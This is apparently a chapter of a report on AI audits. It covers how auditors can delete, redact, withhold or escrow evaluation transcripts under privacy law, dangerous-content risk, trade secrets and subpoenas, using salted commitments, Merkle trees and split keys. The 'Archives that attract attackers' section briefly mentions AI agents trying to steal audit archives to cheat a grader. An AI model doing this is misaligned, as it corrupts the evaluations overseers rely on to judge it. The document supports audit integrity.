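An auditor may have to delete a transcript that names a private person or withhold one that contains a working attack, although nobody has a good reason to rewrite a finished transcript. Most ways of deleting or withholding transcripts leave fewer people able to recheck the verdict.

### Personal data and the right to erasure

A transcript can contain personal data even when the test has nothing to do with people. An agent that searches the web copies names from the pages it opens, and an agent that breaks into a real system may copy its users' files. The auditor's interview notes also name the developer's employees. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often demand that an organisation erase data about them, and the organisation must also delete such data once it has served its purpose. Deleting data from a tamper-evident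 log is awkward because removing an entry breaks the log's hashes.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses the same conflict in blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Blockchains are logs that many computers copy and extend together. A witnessed audit log is simpler, but most of the advice still applies. The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply, or a log's permanence as sufficient reason to keep personal data for as long as the log exists.

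The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a law requires someone to keep. EU rules against money laundering, for example, require some data to be kept for at least five years. The AI laws described earlier don't require an independent auditor to keep its papers, so the auditor would have to justify its own retention period.

The simplest precaution is to replace names with labels such as "Customer 1" in the copy that reviewers read, and to store the list of names separately. But reviewers can't then check whether an agent told to find a particular person found the right one.

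### How a hash can reveal a name

An unsalted hash can reveal the name it is meant to hide. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) describes a demonstration at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, where researchers recovered a volunteer's name from its hash by hashing every name in a directory. According to the same paper, Australians have fewer than 400,000 surnames, which a computer can hash in seconds. Phone numbers are also vulnerable. According to the EDPS's *Introducción al hash como técnica de seudonimización de datos personales* (2019), a desktop computer could hash all the numbers of Spain's largest mobile operator in under 20 seconds.

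A published hash can let readers guess a redacted word in a transcript, though not a whole transcript. Suppose the auditor publishes a transcript with one Australian surname blacked out, along with an unsalted hash of the full text. A reader can put each surname into the gap and hash the result until it matches the published hash, which takes at most 400,000 attempts.

A long random salt keeps readers from guessing the grade in a record. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017) sets the minimum at 112 bits of unpredictability. But a salt works only while it is secret. Each record needs its own salt, because an auditor who revealed a shared salt to prove one grade would let readers guess the others.

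### Deleting a record while the log still verifies

To make deletion possible, the auditor has to prepare before logging anything:

1. For each record *x*ᵢ, draw a new random salt *r*ᵢ and compute the commitment *c*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ).
2. Build the Merkle tree from the commitments alone, so that each leaf is H(0, *c*ᵢ), and send only the root to witnesses.
3. Store the records and salts away from the log, each pair encrypted with its own key.
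4. When a record has to go, destroy the text, the salt and the key, but keep *c*ᵢ.
5. Add an entry to the log that gives the position, date and reason for the deletion.

Deleting a record's text doesn't change the root, because the root depends on *c*ᵢ and not directly on the text. Inclusion proofs for the other records still work, but nobody can reread the deleted record or check what it contained. The salts must be independent. If the auditor computed them all from one master secret, anyone with that secret could recreate a destroyed salt.

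Destroying the key deals with forgotten backups, because an encrypted copy is unreadable without it. The EDPB warns that this lasts only until someone breaks the encryption, and that it fails if the key has already leaked. A salted hash has similar limits. A stronger option is a perfectly hiding commitment, which gives away nothing about the record even to someone with unlimited computing power. One example is

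*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ,

where *m* is the record's hash written as a number, *r* is random, and *g* and *h* are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. For every possible *m*, some *r* gives the same *C*, so once the auditor destroys the record and *r*, *C* fits every record equally well. The drawback is that someone who could work out how *g* and *h* are related, perhaps with a large quantum computer, could make an old commitment match a different record. No commitment scheme can guarantee both secrecy and integrity against unlimited computing power.

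Deletion can also affect the verdict. In the invented audit, the upper end of Wilson's interval was only just below the 20% limit. If the auditor deletes the transcript of one failure, a sceptic can no longer rule out that it was a success, and a thirteenth success would raise the upper end to 21.0%. The auditor can reduce this risk by giving each step of a transcript its own leaf and deleting only the steps that contain the personal data. If the whole transcript must be deleted, an independent reviewer should grade it first and log the grade. Someone other than the developer should also approve the deletion, since the developer could use a privacy request to remove embarrassing evidence.

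### How European authorities treat hashes

The EDPB counts even a salted hash of personal data as personal data, and considers an unsalted hash generally too weak for a public blockchain. It says that once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data. It accepts that the hash can then stay in the log so that others can verify the remaining entries.

Its advice on what to log is harder to follow. One passage favors commitments and keyed hashes when any trace of personal data must be on the blockchain. Another advises against putting hashed personal data there at all, because it is so hard to correct or erase. A cautious auditor would publish only the root and keep the individual commitments in erasable private storage.

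The same dataset can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 (described in Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this to all kinds of data. On this reasoning, a witness who receives only a root, and has no realistic way to get the transcripts or salts, probably holds anonymous data, although the auditor doesn't.

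This argument does not hold if the witness processes the data on the auditor's behalf. Under the draft, whether the data is personal then depends on the auditor's position, so it would be personal for both. A contract that forbids the witness to identify anyone is not enough without technical safeguards. Whether the data is personal may also change as identification methods improve, so the EDPB recommends checking again from time to time.

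The law remains unsettled. Joshi and colleagues report that the ruling led to differing interpretations. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft guidelines. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* says that a proposed reform of the GDPR would write parts of the ruling into the definition of personal data, a change the EDPB opposed. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission stated its view in the title of a 2024 blog post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*.

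### Dangerous content

The transcript of a successful hacking run may contain a working attack, and a transcript from a biology test may contain steps towards a weapon. The usual remedy is to let only vetted experts read such transcripts. The restriction can be temporary for hacking transcripts, because an attack loses most of its value once people have installed the fix. Dangerous biology has no equivalent of a software patch, so those transcripts may have to stay secret indefinitely.

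Secrecy hinders rechecking less than it might seem when the verdict is "below threshold". A sceptic of the invented audit mainly needs the 88 failures, and the most dangerous transcripts are probably the 12 successes. The auditor could publish many of the failures after removing any steps that would help an attacker. Some would still have to stay secret, because an agent that ran out of budget may have completed most of the attack, and a transcript wrongly graded as a failure may contain a complete one.

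Only a few people have both the expertise and the clearance to read the restricted parts of the record, and many of them may have worked for the developer or the auditor. A review by this group is therefore likely to be less independent than a public one.

### Trade secrets and raw reasoning

Transcripts can reveal how a developer's tools work, and a rival could train its own model on the raw reasoning in them. Developers therefore prefer to release summaries, which have the gaps described earlier.

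One compromise is to log a commitment to each passage of raw reasoning along with its summary. After the audit, a public random number selects passages for a trusted reviewer, who compares them with their summaries. If 5% of the summaries left out something important, a random sample of 59 passages would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with such a summary. This works only if the reviewer recognises the omission and the public trusts the reviewer. The developer could also agree to release the raw text after a few years, when it would be less useful to rivals.

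Auditors may also have secrets, such as the grading rubric. Bicakci's attested bundles let outsiders check which rubric an agency used without reading it, but they can't judge the rubric's quality from its hash, so someone independent still needs to read it.

### Test questions spoiled by publication

Publishing a transcript usually reveals the task. Developers may then train later models on it, deliberately or by accident, in which case a high score no longer shows ability. Keeping every task secret avoids this but prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones.

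The auditor can release some tasks and retire them. In the invented audit, the auditor would first log a commitment to each task, transcript and grade. A public random number drawn afterwards would select 20 of the 100 tasks for release, and inclusion proofs would show that the auditor hadn't substituted easier ones. If eight grades were wrong, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one of the 20 released transcripts had been misgraded. The other 80 tasks would remain usable, and the auditor would write 20 new ones for the next audit. The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores from different years less comparable.

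### Archives that attract attackers

An archive of many audits would contain working attacks, unpublished tests and raw reasoning from several developers, so it would be worth more to a thief than any single audit. AI agents might also try to steal it, especially when looking for a way to cheat a grader, as the Hugging Face attackers were.

Encryption helps only if the thief can't also steal the key. Several organisations can therefore hold shares of the key, using a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To let any two of three holders recover a key *K*, the auditor picks a random number *a* and computes

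*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax*,

keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. With *K* = 7, *a* = 3 and the prime 11, the three shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. Two shares determine the line and therefore *K*. One share reveals nothing, because for every possible *K* there is some *a* that fits it. Real keys use far larger numbers, and requiring three holders takes a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line.

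Suppose five organisations hold shares and any three can recover the key. If each has an independent 10% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the key is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder and 41% if all five shares were needed. A thief with an independent 10% chance of stealing each share also has about a 0.9% chance of getting enough of them. These risks are higher if the holders use the same software and one flaw exposes them all.

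Split keys make reading and erasure slower. To erase a key, at least three of the five holders must destroy their shares, because any three remaining shares could rebuild it. Each transcript should have its own key, so that opening or deleting one doesn't affect the others. Once the holders have opened a transcript for a reviewer, they can't stop the reviewer from copying it.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

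A court can demand records that their owner meant to keep private. In January 2026, a judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the plaintiffs had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work, but the court refused. The judge found that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order gave users enough privacy.

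These were customers' chats, and a court might treat audit records differently. But the limit on quantity would do little to protect an audited developer. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so 20 million is a tiny fraction. An audit may have only 100 transcripts, and a court could easily ask for all of them.

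A court can also stop deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* recounts that OpenAI had earlier opposed an order to preserve chat logs, partly because the order conflicted with its retention policies, and lost. A court could likewise order an auditor to keep a key that the auditor had promised to destroy after seven years. Destroying the key early because a lawsuit seemed likely would look like hiding evidence.

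A developer that fears this may share less with auditors or insist that the auditors keep nothing. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, gives the standard privacy advice to keep data no longer than necessary. An auditor can follow it by publishing a deletion schedule before the audit, but doubts about a verdict may arise after the records are deleted. Legislators could instead bar the use of voluntary audit records in lawsuits. That would encourage developers to cooperate, but people harmed by a model might lose their best evidence.

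### Who can still recheck the verdict

Selective disclosure means showing part of a record while proving that it belongs to the whole. Suppose a transcript has 500 steps, each with its own salted leaf, and three of them contain an attack. The auditor publishes 497 steps with their salts, and only the commitments for the other three. Anyone can recompute the root, see where the gaps are, and check that nobody has altered the published steps. But a reader can't tell whether the missing steps would change the grade, and an auditor who chooses the gaps freely can hide inconvenient steps. The auditor should therefore log in advance the rule for withholding steps.

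A sealed annex is a confidential part of the report that goes to a named body, such as a regulator. The public report should include a salted commitment to it. With on-site access, reviewers read the records on the developer's premises. With escrow, a third party keeps an encrypted copy and releases it under agreed conditions, such as a serious accident or the developer's bankruptcy.

| Arrangement | Who can recheck | Main weakness |
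|---|---|---|
| Redacted Merkle leaves | Anyone, using the published steps | The hidden steps may decide the grade |
| Sealed annex | The body that receives it | The public has to trust that body |
| Access on site | Reviewers the developer admits | The developer can end access, and reviewers may not be able to use their own tools |
| Escrow | Anyone who meets the release conditions | The conditions may not cover the dispute that arises |
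| Split keys | Anyone whom enough key holders approve | Holders may refuse, respond slowly or lose their shares |

An auditor can combine these options. In the invented audit, the auditor could publish the plan, the grades, the analysis code and the redacted failures, give a regulator the 12 successes in a sealed annex, and put the raw reasoning in escrow under a split key. A sceptic could then check the arithmetic and many of the failures, and would need the regulator or the key holders only for cases the redactions left unclear.

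### What the size of a record reveals

Encryption hides a record's text but not usually its length. A very short transcript may therefore indicate that the model refused the task, and a very long one that it ran out of budget. In a medical example from *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026), a large record may show that a patient had a scan.

Kao's solution is to make every log entry the same size. Each entry has a fixed number of fields, such as the input, the output, the model version and the link to other entries. Each field contains a hash, and a signature covers them all. Kao has found 8 to 12 fields sufficient for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. With 12 hashes of 32 bytes, the fields take up 384 bytes, regardless of the event's length.

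The design's basic procedure hashes each field without a salt, a weakness that matters for audits. If a field held only the grade, all successes would share one hash and all failures another. An outsider with the 100 entries could sort them into groups of 12 and 88 and learn the result before publication. Kao leaves the content of the fields to system designers and acknowledges that a poor choice could undermine privacy. Adding a random salt to each field would fix the weakness without changing the size of the entry.

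Kao's prototype created about 35,000 entries a second on one processor thread, in tests that used only artificial data. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, which has applied for patents on some details of the design, so an auditor should check the licence terms before adopting it.

Constant-size entries don't hide the length of the stored transcripts, so the auditor can pad each transcript to the next power of two, which at most doubles the storage. The number and timing of entries also remain visible. Sending entries in batches hides the exact times but leaves longer periods in which someone could alter a record unnoticed. The auditor shouldn't hide the number of runs, because readers need it to notice missing runs.

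### The price of storage and of people

Storing the evidence is cheap. The estimates below assume four bytes per token, three copies, seven years of storage, and a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. The 60,000 runs, which used 25.58 billion tokens, come from Bjarnason and colleagues. The billion tokens per task is the upper figure from Mohl and colleagues. The model size is based on the 229-billion-parameter model that Asad and Grunseid tested, at two bytes per parameter. The size of the environment images is a guess.

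| Stored item | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the invented audit (50 million tokens) | 0.2 GB | $1 |
| Transcripts of 60,000 agent runs | 100 GB | $500 |
| Transcripts of 100 tasks with a billion tokens each | 400 GB | $2,000 |
| 100 environment images of 5 GB each | 500 GB | $2,500 |
| The model's weights | 458 GB | $2,300 |

The transcripts may be smaller than this, since token totals often include the earlier conversation again each time the harness calls the model. Securing the weights would cost far more than storing them.

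Staff time costs much more than storage. Reading the hypothetical audit's 50 million tokens, or roughly 37 million words, would take one person about 2,500 hours at 250 words a minute and cost $375,000 at $150 an hour. Redacting the transcripts by hand would require this much reading, so an auditor would probably use software to find sensitive passages and have people check them. A sealed annex avoids most of this work because its readers can see the full text.

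Reviewing a sample costs less. Two vetted experts spending a week each in a secure room would cost about $12,000 at the same rate, not including the room. Someone also has to answer erasure requests, coordinate the key holders and arrange access for reviewers. Even at two hours a month, that would add about $25,000 over seven years.
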